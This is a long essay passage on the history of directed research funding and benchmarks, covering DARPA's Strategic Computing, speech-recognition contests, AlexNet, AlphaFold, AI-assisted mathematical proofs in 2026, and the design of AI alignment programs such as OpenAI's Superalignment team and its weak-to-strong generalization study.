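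The project did build five parallel machines, a database system, and programs for legal reasoning and proving theorems. It also trained a generation of Japanese computer scientists. But ordinary processors improved so quickly that standard workstations soon outperformed the specialized machines, and few people wanted to buy them.

Inferences per second were easy to count but a poor measure of intelligence. A faster machine could draw more conclusions from its rules, but people still had to write the rules. Building five machines gave the project some protection against bad engineering, but none against logic programming being the wrong approach, because all five depended on it.

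### The Strategic Computing program

The Japanese project alarmed American officials. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, responded with the Strategic Computing program. According to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computer research between 1983 and 1993 trying to achieve machine intelligence. The Reagan administration's military buildup helped the agency get the money, and recent advances in chip design made the goal look feasible.

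DARPA commissioned this history but withdrew its support before the historians finished. They never got full access to the agency's records and found more and better documents in former employees' garages and attics. Their account is therefore fairly independent, though incomplete.

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, conceived the program as a pyramid. Facilities for designing and making chips were at the bottom, followed by microelectronics, computer architecture and AI software, with machine intelligence at the top. Progress at each level was meant to support the level above. The finished machines were supposed to run ten billion instructions per second and see, hear, speak and think like a person. DARPA also promised applications to each armed service. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, the Army was to get robotic vehicles, the Navy software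 for managing battles, and the Air Force an automated assistant for its pilots.

In its first public demonstration in 1985, the Army's vehicle followed about a kilometer of road at walking speed. By 1987 it could reach about 20 kilometers per hour on its test route. Roland and Shiman call part of this story "The Tyranny of the Demonstration". A team that has to perform on a particular road by a particular date has good reason to tune its software to that road, even if the work is little use elsewhere.

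Roland and Shiman conclude that the program had some remarkable technical successes but never connected its levels. The AI work at the top of the pyramid shows why this was hard. Much of it was on expert systems, which apply if-then rules written by hand. These worked on narrow tasks, such as interpreting the output of a laboratory instrument. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes a medical system that diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had entered the fact that men can't have such a disease. DARPA could not have fixed this by building faster computers or improving any other lower level of the pyramid.

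The cancer virus program had also tried to prepare every stage at once before anyone had confirmed its main assumption. The review *ARPA and SCI* similarly suggests that many of Strategic Computing's goals were premature. DARPA did better with DART, a more modest AI tool that helped the military schedule the transport of people and supplies. DART came into use in 1991, and by 1995 it had reportedly saved as much as DARPA had spent on AI in the previous 30 years. The problem was much more mature because planners already knew what a good transport schedule looked like.

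DARPA's managers also had trouble telling how well the research was going. Koch and Peterson quote Roland and Shiman's finding that some managers lacked the expertise to assess the work they funded. Researchers avoided embarrassing one another in front of managers, who instead looked for signs such as nervousness and sweating in the speakers at project meetings.

### A fixed test for speech recognition

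DARPA had earlier given AI researchers a great deal of freedom. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its first computing office in the early 1960s, believed in funding people rather than projects. The agency gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963. For about three decades, MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon received grants of $2 million to $3 million a year with few conditions. The leading researchers helped plan the agency's program. When their explanations of the military value of their work were too weak, DARPA's staff wrote the explanations for them.

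Koch and Peterson argue that this approach failed because the researchers never agreed on what intelligence was or how to test a theory of it. Rival schools demonstrated their programs on toy problems, such as moving blocks in a simulated world, and success on these rarely carried over to harder problems. This was a failure of curiosity-driven research, but DARPA had given the freedom to a small circle of researchers, most of whom assumed that intelligence consisted of manipulating symbols according to rules. Because they shared this assumption, their projects were likely to fail together.

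Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. In 1969 the Bell Labs executive John Pierce compared its appeal to that of schemes for extracting gold from the sea, curing cancer or going to the moon. In 1985 the DARPA program manager Allen Sears, who had only a small budget for the subject, proposed a way to show immediately what the agency was getting for its money, which became known as the common task method. DARPA gave every team the same recordings to develop its system with, then tested the systems on recordings the teams had never heard. It scored all the teams by the same formula, required them to share their methods, and repeated the contest regularly with new material.

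According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), Bill Highleyman had already outlined many of the idea's principles in a 1959 doctoral thesis on recognizing handwriting. But DARPA had the money to make a whole field adopt the idea.

Charles Wayne, another DARPA manager, organized the first contest in 1987. A team from Carnegie Mellon entered a system based on rules about language. The company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which uses recordings to estimate how likely each sound is to follow another and then searches for the most probable sequence of words. The statistical system won narrowly that year and easily the next, when five more teams competed. Researchers had known about such models since the 1960s. Many linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering", and one contest did more to change their minds than years of argument had.

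The score was the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "send the second truck to the north gate" and the system writes "send a second truck to north gate now", it has made one error of each kind in eight words, for an error rate of 37.5 percent.

*Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*, an account from the government standards institute that ran the tests, shows how the method worked in the 1990s. Teams first transcribed people reading newspaper articles aloud. When they got good at this, managers moved them on to radio and television news, which has background music, telephone calls and unrehearsed speech. The best error rate fell from 27 percent in a 1995 trial to 13.5 percent in 1998, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because the trial used a single business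 program and the later test used a wider mix of broadcasts. Still, teams got feedback much faster than Strategic Computing's researchers did on machine intelligence.

The most accurate system in 1998 needed about 2,000 hours to transcribe an hour of speech. The error rate didn't reflect this, so the organizers ran a second contest for systems that took less than ten hours per hour of speech. The best of these got 16.1 percent of words wrong.

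The error rate also counts all words equally, so a system that drops "not" from an order gets the same penalty as one that drops "the". Error rates in the field were also two to four times those in evaluations, according to a 2000 slide from ISIP, a university speech laboratory. By that estimate, the system that scored 13.5 percent would have had an error rate of 27 to 54 percent in the field.

For some uses, though, the errors mattered less than the score suggested, so even a good proxy task has to be checked separately for each use. In another 1998 test, researchers searched news broadcasts for stories on a given subject. The best search system scored 0.567 with perfect transcripts and 0.508 with transcripts from speech recognition software, only about a tenth lower. A story about a plane crash mentions the crash many times, so the search can still find it when some of the words are wrong.

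### Neural networks out of fashion

Neural networks had already been through one cycle of enthusiasm and disappointment. In the 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built a simple network called the perceptron, and *Science* covered it under the headline "Human Brains Replaced?" In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that perceptrons couldn't solve certain simple problems, and most research on neural networks stopped.

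Neural network research revived in the 1980s with networks that had extra layers between input and output, which removed this limitation. Researchers trained them by backpropagation, which compares the network's answer with the correct one and works backward through the layers to find how much each connection contributed to the error. Backpropagation calculates the adjustments to all the connections together. Changing one connection slightly at a time and checking whether the answers improve would take 60 million trials to adjust each connection once in a network with 60 million connections.

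Even so, training was slow and often gave poor results. By the early 2000s, most researchers preferred statistical methods that were easier to use and at least as accurate. A funder that relied on contest scores would have had good reason to drop neural networks, and DARPA was moving toward relying on such measures. A researcher interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) recalled that the agency used to fund wild ideas that might lead to a breakthrough, but that its attitude under the director appointed in 2001 was "show me the metrics".

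The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a nonprofit funded largely by governments, took the opposite approach. It had supported Geoffrey Hinton, a leading neural network researcher, since 1987. According to Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others proposed a new program in 2004, and Hinton led it for ten years. The program aimed to find out how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to build machines that learn in similar ways. Mel Silverman, the physician who recommended programs to CIFAR, liked the group's ambition and its willingness to risk being shunned by colleagues.

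The program received about $10 million over ten years, around a hundredth of what Strategic Computing had cost. Split among 20 researchers, it would have given each $50,000 a year, far too little to run a laboratory, but it could pay to bring them together. In 2005 the program started a week-long summer school, with 28 participants chosen by competition. At the University of Toronto's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* in 2007, Hinton taught an efficient way to train networks with many layers, and other speakers lectured on human vision.

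The investigators chose the problem and the methods, but CIFAR kept the right to end the program. A committee of four or five outside experts reviews each program every five years (CIFAR, 2020). This is close to the contract that Manso's model recommends for exploration, since researchers had time to fail and try something else before anyone judged the results.

The program is a good example of what a small amount of long-term funding can do, but it is hard to say how much difference it made. Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades before 2004 and would probably have continued. Canada's research council for science and engineering also funded the work, and University of Toronto slides credit both funders. CIFAR also has an interest in telling the story, and people remember this program because it succeeded.

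### What the 2012 breakthrough needed

In 2012 Hinton and two of his students entered a neural network they had built, called AlexNet, in a public contest to identify objects in photographs. Its error rate was more than ten percentage points lower than any competing method's. Within a few years, most AI research was on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

Koch and Peterson point out that AlexNet's design was nearly the same as that of a network Yann LeCun had built in 1989. The main difference was that LeCun's network had about 10,000 adjustable numbers and AlexNet had 60 million. Training a network that large required several things that hadn't existed in 1989 and that came from quite different kinds of organization.

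| What AlexNet needed | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The network design | Research at Bell Labs, a company laboratory, in the 1980s |
| Fast parallel chips | Graphics processors that Nvidia sold for video games |
| A way to train networks on those chips | Andrew Ng and students at Stanford in the late 2000s |
| About 1.3 million labeled photographs | ImageNet, a university project that paid online workers to label them |
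| A public comparison with other methods | The ImageNet contest, held from 2010 to 2017 |

Ng also belonged to the CIFAR program, so the same small community helped solve part of the hardware problem. But neither CIFAR nor DARPA could have paid for the decades of chip development that computer games made profitable. Planners in Japan and at DARPA had been right that AI would need many processors working at once, but they had tried to build the machines too early, and for programs that could make little use of the extra speed.

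The contest mattered because many researchers wouldn't have believed the result otherwise. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls a lot of stigma around deep learning, and thinks the field might have taken many more years to accept it without a test that everyone understood. The 1987 speech contest had helped statistical models gain acceptance in the same way. Both methods were unpopular, but they won because the scoring didn't depend on the judges' opinions of them.

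Koch and Peterson argue from this history that a field can make rapid progress without undirected research. They have a good case that AI advanced fastest after outside funders chose the tasks and how to score them. However, funders who run a contest can only choose among the methods people enter. Neural networks were available in 2012 because a few researchers had kept improving them through years when the networks scored no better than the alternatives. If every funder had adopted DARPA's method in 2001, there might have been many fewer of these researchers.

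The contests have since made it harder for researchers to do this again. Koch and Peterson examined 90,000 AI papers published between 1993 and 2018 and found that the number on deep learning rose sharply after 2013, while the numbers on several competing approaches stayed roughly flat. They attribute this partly to publishing incentives. If researchers need a record score to get published, the safest plan is to slightly improve the method that holds the record. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems with AI testing, repeats this criticism and adds that the tests suit deep learning because its scores rise reliably with larger models.

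The other approaches may have been worse, and counting papers can't rule this out. But some of them had advantages that the contests didn't measure, such as needing less data or producing decisions that people could understand. Researchers seem to have put less effort into these, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict.

### The ARPA model

Admirers of DARPA, which was originally called ARPA, have copied its methods in other fields. The US Department of Energy has run a version called ARPA-E since 2009, and Britain has one called ARIA. In the ARPA model, a program manager chooses a technical problem, funds several teams with competing methods, checks their progress against milestones and ends the projects that do badly. Managers usually serve for only a few years. A specified call may describe the product the funder wants, whereas an ARPA manager normally leaves the method to the applicants.

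DARPA hasn't always followed the model. Licklider let researchers set their own agenda, Strategic Computing followed a master plan, and the speech contests picked winners by score. Roland and Shiman report that veterans of the agency's computing programs believe they spend public money better than other funders do. The methods varied so much that it is hard to say which of them deserves the credit.

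In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney studied how managers at ARPA-E choose projects. Outside experts score the proposals, but the managers don't have to follow the scores. Goldstein and Kearney found that managers tended to favor proposals the experts disagreed about, especially when at least one expert rated them highly. Suppose four reviewers give one proposal scores of 4, 4, 3 and 3 out of 5, and another 5, 5, 2 and 1. An ordinary panel that ranks proposals by their average score would choose the first, at 3.5 against 3.25, but an ARPA-E manager might well choose the second. In 2004 a proposal on neural networks would probably have received divided scores like the second proposal's.

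Taking such risks costs less if the agency can stop the failures early. Suppose it has $30 million, and each project costs $1 million a year for three years. It could fund ten projects to the end. With the same money, it could start 18, stop 12 after the first year and finish the other six. The second plan tries almost twice as many ideas, but it is better only if the first year's results help the manager recognize the best projects. Otherwise, the agency is choosing at random which projects to continue, and it finishes six instead of ten.

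In *Know When to Fold 'Em* (2020), Goldstein and Kearney describe how ARPA-E's managers change milestones, budgets and schedules while projects are under way. This shows that the managers use their authority, but not that their choices lead to better energy technology. To find out whether they do, we would need to know what became of the projects the managers rejected or stopped.

In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) expect the ARPA model to work when research serves a broad mission and the technology is at an early stage, when progress is slow but could soon speed up. The existing system for funding and using new ideas should also be working badly, so that a manager can find good ideas that others have missed. They also think managers need the authority to design programs, choose projects and change them, in an agency flexible enough to allow this.

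The condition about timing is the hardest to apply in advance. Logic programming in 1982 and neural networks in 2004 both looked like early technologies that might soon improve rapidly. A manager who gave each three years to meet a milestone would probably have stopped both.

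## Protein structure prediction and mathematics

After AlexNet, a few companies built neural networks far larger than any university could afford, and some of these companies applied them to famous scientific problems. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, started on protein structure in 2016. OpenAI and Anthropic later turned to mathematics. In both fields people could easily check whether a proposed answer was right, which they couldn't do for a proposed cancer virus or a simulated brain.

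### A blind test for protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Around 1960 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen unfolded an enzyme and found that it could refold by itself. This suggested that the sequence of amino acids determines the shape, so a computer should be able to predict the shape from the sequence. Until that was possible, biologists had to find each shape by experiment, which could take years for a single protein. They usually grew crystals of the protein and fired X-rays at them.

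Researchers sometimes claimed to have solved the prediction problem, but they had tested their methods on proteins whose shapes they already knew. In 1994 the computational biologist John Moult and colleagues started the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest that prevented this. Every two years, experimenters supply the sequences of proteins whose structures they haven't yet published. Teams send in predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the real structures. CASP works much like DARPA's speech contests.

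Assessors calculate the main score by laying the predicted structure over the real one and measuring how far each amino acid is from its correct position. They average the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter). If 60 percent are within 1 ångström, 80 percent within 2, 90 percent within 4 and all within 8, the score is 82.5. A prediction can earn points for being roughly right, so a team can see its method improving long before its predictions are accurate.

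From 2006 to 2016, the best median score on the hardest proteins, those unlike any protein with a known structure, stayed between roughly 30 and 40. DeepMind first entered in 2018 with AlphaFold and scored just under 60. In 2020, the second version of AlphaFold scored 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 across all proteins. Moult considers a score of about 90 comparable to an experimental result, since experiments also contain small errors. The second version's typical error was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best team.

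### What DeepMind inherited

AlphaFold was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures that crystallographers started in 1971 with seven entries. By 2020 it had about 170,000. Most came from laboratories that wanted to understand a particular protein, not to train a computer to predict other structures.

The team also built on earlier work that used evolution to get information about a protein's shape. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein and a mutation makes one bulkier, the protein may stop working unless the other becomes smaller. Over millions of years, such pairs tend to change together, so a researcher can compare thousands of related sequences to predict which parts of the chain are in contact. Around 2010, academic groups found statistical methods for separating real contacts from indirect correlations, such as when A and C change together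 only because both touch B. In 2016, Jinbo Xu's group in Chicago improved the predictions with a deep neural network. The first AlphaFold predicted distances as well as contacts.

The problem was therefore fairly mature when DeepMind arrived, and in some ways it had been for years. Ahdritz and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, trained an open copy of AlphaFold on about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual number, and it reached nearly the same accuracy. The data bank had that many structures by about 2000. But they also used modern sequence collections, fast chips and a network design that nobody had in 2000, so the result doesn't show that someone could have built AlphaFold then.

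### One team and many laboratories

DeepMind's managers chose the problem and judged the work largely by its accuracy on structures the network had not seen. The team could run such tests at any time instead of waiting two years for the next contest. After winning in 2018, it replaced most of its design with a new one in which a single network predicted the positions of the atoms from the sequences. An academic group with a winning method would normally have published improvements to it instead, because its students and its next grant depended on papers.

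The 2021 paper on the second version of AlphaFold has 34 authors and credits 19 of them with equal contributions. Physicists, biologists and software engineers worked on one system for years, which is hard to arrange in a university, where each student needs a separate piece of work. After the 2018 CASP contest, the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had competed in CASP, wrote that academic groups exchanged ideas too rarely, often waiting until the contest to do so. Computing power mattered less than people often assume. The final training run used 128 processor cores for less than two weeks, although the experiments leading up to it must have used far more computing power.

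There is a little evidence about how long universities would have taken without DeepMind. DeepMind outlined its method at the end of 2020. By the following July, David Baker's group at the University of Washington had built a system almost as accurate, with far fewer people. Baker's group already knew that the problem could be solved and roughly how, so universities working alone would have taken at least seven months longer than DeepMind.

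The NIH had also tried to solve the same problem directly. In 2000 it started the Protein Structure Initiative, whose long-range goal was to make the structures of most proteins easy to obtain from their DNA sequences. Large centers would determine a few structures from each protein family by experiment, and biologists would then use these to model the other members. The initiative ran until 2015, cost more than $750 million and produced more than 6,000 structures.

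Structural genomics did well by its own measures. Chandonia and Brenner (2006), in *The Impact of Structural Genomics*, found that structural genomics centers produced about half of the first structures for new protein families in the year to January 2005, and that the most efficient American center spent about a quarter as much per structure as a traditional laboratory. But the best traditional laboratories were about as efficient, and other scientists cited their papers more. Those laboratories studied proteins they already had a reason to study, while the centers often solved structures of proteins whose function nobody knew.

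The initiative was as directed and as easy to measure as AlphaFold. Its weakness was that each new structure cost about as much as the last. Even at $50,000 each, determining 200 million structures by experiment would cost $10 trillion. Once a prediction method works, each further prediction costs almost nothing. The initiative's structures helped to train AlphaFold, but they make up only about 4 percent of the data bank. That share probably understates their value as training data, since so many came from new families. Judging from the OpenFold result, though, AlphaFold would have worked nearly as well without them.

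Since 2022, biologists have been able to look up predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all of those in the public catalogs. Predicting the shape of a single, stable protein is now routine. Later systems also predict how proteins attach to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. In the 2024 contest, RNA structures and the fit between antibodies and their targets were still much harder to predict.

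Some of the remaining problems are of a different kind. In 2021 AlphaFold could confidently predict the positions of only 58 percent of the amino acids in human proteins, and many of the others belong to stretches that have no fixed shape. Other proteins work by switching between shapes, but the standard prediction shows only one. Biologists also used to use "the protein folding problem" to mean both predicting a protein's shape and explaining how the protein finds that shape within seconds. CASP scored only the predictions, and AlphaFold doesn't explain the process.

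### Three famous problems in 2026

Mathematicians can check an answer even more strictly than biologists can, because checking a proof requires no measurement. In 2026 AI systems settled three of the best-known open questions in mathematics.

| Result | How the search was organized | How the proof was checked |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture disproved (May) | An internal OpenAI model | Nine outside mathematicians verified it |
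| Riemann hypothesis proved (November) | A number theorist at Anthropic guided Claude for months | Several computer programs checked it |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture disproved (December) | An internal OpenAI model | A computer program checked the main theorem |

The first question comes from Paul Erdős, who asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On a suitable grid, the number of such pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that in any arrangement it grows more slowly than n raised to any fixed power above 1, such as n^1.001. OpenAI's model found arrangements that exceed this limit. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026) reports the outside verification of the result. Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch *Transformation* quotes the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers, who observed that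 the model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", though no human deserved credit for the solution itself.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the nontrivial zeros of a certain function lie on one line. These zeros describe how the prime numbers are distributed, and the hypothesis gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value. In August 2026, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had made progress on a related problem. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, kept working on it with Claude and announced a proof on November 20.

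*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's account of the work, which gives some idea of who did what. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis in a simpler setting, where polynomials replace whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, builds a polynomial that vanishes many times at every point to be counted. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes ten times at each point, there can be at most 100 points. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repeated vanishing. Alpöge had found new ideas in a toy problem and steered Claude to a setting where they might apply. Claude then proposed using a long chain of operations called theta lifts in place of repeated vanishing, and far outpaced Alpöge from then on.

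Alpöge's timeline starts on October 6, when OpenAI published a result related to Stepanov's method, and ends with the full proof on November 16. So a rival's published work may have helped, as the public genome data had helped Celera. By contrast, OpenAI's release that month contained hundreds of results (counts vary from 377 to 706), most of which came from a single prompt, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. In Quanta Magazine's view, the Riemann proof, unlike other recent AI results, needed the expertise of the person guiding it.

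In December OpenAI's model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Michael Freedman had proved in 1982 that any four-dimensional space with the basic topological features of a sphere can be continuously deformed into the standard one. The conjecture held that this can always be done without sharp creases. OpenAI's six papers construct "exotic" spheres that can't be deformed this way, and give two separate arguments. One uses lasagna modules, which Kim Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich had already defined. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026), Morrison is delighted that the argument follows a program Morrison had helped to develop.

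### Proofs that a computer can check

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, but no paper. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version would be about 60,000 pages long, and that Alpöge admitted an earlier figure of 250,000 was a joke. Experts couldn't understand the short summary either. One told Quanta Magazine that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

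Lean can check such a proof because its kernel, a fairly small program, tests every step against fixed rules of logic. People don't have to read the steps, but they do have to check that the theorem at the end is the right one. Someone could, dishonestly or by mistake, define "zero" so that the function has hardly any. The hypothesis would then be easy to prove but would imply nothing about primes.

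Two other mathematicians, Loeffler and Stoll (2025), had in effect dealt with this risk before anyone had a proof. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, they wrote a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics. On November 21 the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed with two independent tools that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement. The kernel and several separately written checkers also accepted the proof, so a bug in one program could not have let an error through. The whole process took about a day, whereas mathematicians needed around three years to check Grigori Perelman's much shorter proof of the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.

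Lean covers less of what OpenAI published on the four-dimensional result. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) notes that a separate build accepted the proof that one exotic sphere exists, but the papers also argue that there are infinitely many. The Lean proof follows the second of the two arguments and leaves out the lasagna modules. Morrison joked about the unchecked argument, "So maybe it is nonsense!", and posted an outline of the missing Lean proof so that other people's AI systems could help complete it.

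A Lean proof can also fail to support the paper that comes with it. Torres describes how Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen examined OpenAI's earlier solution of a problem about fluid flow and showed that its Lean proof doesn't correspond to its written proof. Checking the Lean proof therefore didn't verify the written one. The theorem is still true in such a case, but readers can't rely on the written proof to explain why.

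Mathlib played much the same role here as the Protein Data Bank had for AlphaFold. Contributors at many universities add definitions and theorems that anyone can reuse. At one workshop, participants spent five eight-hour days finishing a proof of the century-old prime number theorem. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out that the pieces they wrote will speed up later work. AI companies would not have needed to fund that theorem for its own sake, but they benefited from a library that already contained the basic number theory.

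### When a direct attack makes sense

These cases support the narrow conclusion that easy, reliable checking favors a direct attack even on very hard problems, once enough theory exists. A company can let a model try thousands of ideas if the wrong ones are easy to reject, and nobody has to trust the company or the model when an idea works.

Checking gives less guidance in mathematics than in protein prediction. A CASP score that rises from 40 to 45 shows that a method is improving. Lean can confirm that each step is valid, but not that it leads toward a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Similarly, the test on bacteria couldn't show chemists which way to synthesize penicillin. That guidance had to come from existing theory and from people like Alpöge who knew it well. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, said the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

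Hardly anyone had recognized that the theory was ready. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Experienced forecasters had given a 10 percent chance that AI would solve any further Millennium problem (each carries a million-dollar prize) by the end of 2026. In March Tao had explained that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect its proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. The proof may turn out to contain one of these. Either way, experts would probably have told a funder that the problem wasn't mature.

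Selection bias is a problem here too, because companies announce the problems they solve and rarely list the ones they tried. The Riemann hypothesis is better evidence than most, since people had named it for years as a test of advanced AI. P versus NP, a question about which problems computers can solve quickly, is still open, even though a Lean proof of it would be just as easy to check. Mowshowitz reports that bettors put the chance of a solution before 2028 above 50 percent after the Riemann announcement, up from 5 percent a week earlier.

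### Longer records and an open question

A search can also produce checkable results without doing much to answer the main question. An elliptic curve is a kind of cubic equation in two variables. Mathematicians can combine two solutions in fractions to make a third, and the curve's rank is the number of independent solutions from which they can generate infinitely many others. They have long wondered whether ranks have an upper limit.

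In 2006 Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 by searching a family of high-rank curves for exceptional members. Raising the record to 29 took another 18 years. Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve* reports that Claude found curves of rank at least 30 and 31 in the summer of 2026. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Claude took only days to beat the old record. By October 17 Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had retaken the record with a curve of rank at least 32. *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) prints the equation and the 32 solutions, so anyone with suitable software can check them.

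Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) treats these searches as extensions of Elkies's technique. They were well suited to AI because the method already existed and every candidate was easy to test. But no list of records can prove that ranks have no limit or show that they have one. Settling the question will take an argument that covers all curves.

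### Whether an answer is enough

On September 11, 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields medalists argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI companies are pursuing the wrong goal. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign of progress in understanding, because whoever solved it almost certainly had a new idea, which others would then simplify until students could learn it. An AI company that wants the solution as a benchmark can get it without a new idea or the work of simplifying one. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and the medalists fear that AI will produce so many true-or-false answers that too few people will be left to develop the ideas. More than 7,200 people signed the statement within five days.

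The Riemann proof, which came two months later, fits their description well. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they had been nearly certain of that already, and most of them wanted to know why it is true.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, and that people no longer mourn the skills once needed to find longitude at sea. His argument works better for some theorems, such as the Riemann hypothesis, than for others. Hundreds of papers and books had worked out what follows if the hypothesis is true, and their results now hold whether or not anyone understands the proof. The longitude comparison is weaker, because a sailor only needs the position, while the medalists are talking about people whose job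 is to explain.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, makes the stronger reply. Doğan agrees that understanding is the goal, but points out that universities and journals have rewarded the number of papers for decades, so the companies did not invent the proxy. Doğan also questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems without getting any better at understanding them. Some early evidence supports this doubt. When Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI, readers using AI models found problems in it within about eight hours, which takes some ability to follow an argument written for people.

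Gowers, who also declined to sign, begins *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) by describing an attempt, at about age 11, to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes. The attempt failed, but Gowers discovered that repeatedly taking differences of successive nth powers always ends in a constant. Leonhard Euler had proved the case of cubes two centuries earlier, yet Gowers still learned from trying it. Students can likewise learn from problems that a machine has solved. It is less clear who will pay professional mathematicians to spend years working out why a 60,000-page proof is true, when the company that produced it could announce another result in that time.

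## Directed programs in AI alignment

Nobody has a test for AI alignment as reliable as those for protein structures and proofs, least of all for systems more capable than the people testing them. Despite this, a company and two British public bodies have set up programs since 2023 to work on alignment, and the programs differ greatly in how closely they direct the research.

| | Superalignment | Safeguarded AI | Alignment Project |
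|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal | OpenAI | The program director at ARIA | The UK AI Security Institute |
| Who chose the methods | The team | The director chose the approach, and applicants proposed the details | Applicants, with a published list of suggested problems |
| How success was to be judged | By whether the evidence convinced other researchers | By working demonstrations with mathematical guarantees | By expert review of each proposal |
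| What happened | OpenAI disbanded the team after about ten months | ARIA cancelled one of three parts and turned to cybersecurity | The institute funded 60 projects, and results have begun to appear |

### OpenAI's four-year plan

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) committed the team to solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027 in the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). OpenAI promised the work 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023.

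Companies mostly align current models by having people rate the models' answers and training the models to give answers that people rate highly. This depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. If a future model writes a million lines of complicated code, its users may be unable to tell whether the code is safe to run.

The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to have it do much of the remaining work. The researchers would first have to align this system. They proposed to train it using other AI systems to help judge work that people find hard to evaluate, and then to search automatically for bad behavior and for warning signs in its internal workings. Finally, they would test their methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods detected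 the misalignment.

The standard of success was unusual for a mission. According to a footnote to the announcement, solving the problem includes convincing machine learning and safety researchers, with evidence and arguments, that it is solved. Scientists judge curiosity-driven research in much the same way, and they can take decades to agree.

### Weak models supervising strong ones

The team's main published result was *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, December 2023). Nobody can yet practice supervising superhuman AI, so the researchers used a small AI model to supervise a much larger one.

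They first trained the small model on a task using correct answers. It then labeled new examples, making some mistakes, and they trained the large model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. The result is the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the large model, or student, recovers:

(student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

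Suppose the small model gets 60 percent of answers right and the large model's ceiling is 90 percent. If the large model gets 75 percent right after training on the small model's labels, it has recovered half the gap.

The large model copied some of its supervisor's mistakes but almost always ended up more accurate than the supervisor. When a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. Burns and colleagues think this is possible because a large model already knows a lot about such tasks, so training on the supervisor's labels only has to bring that knowledge out.

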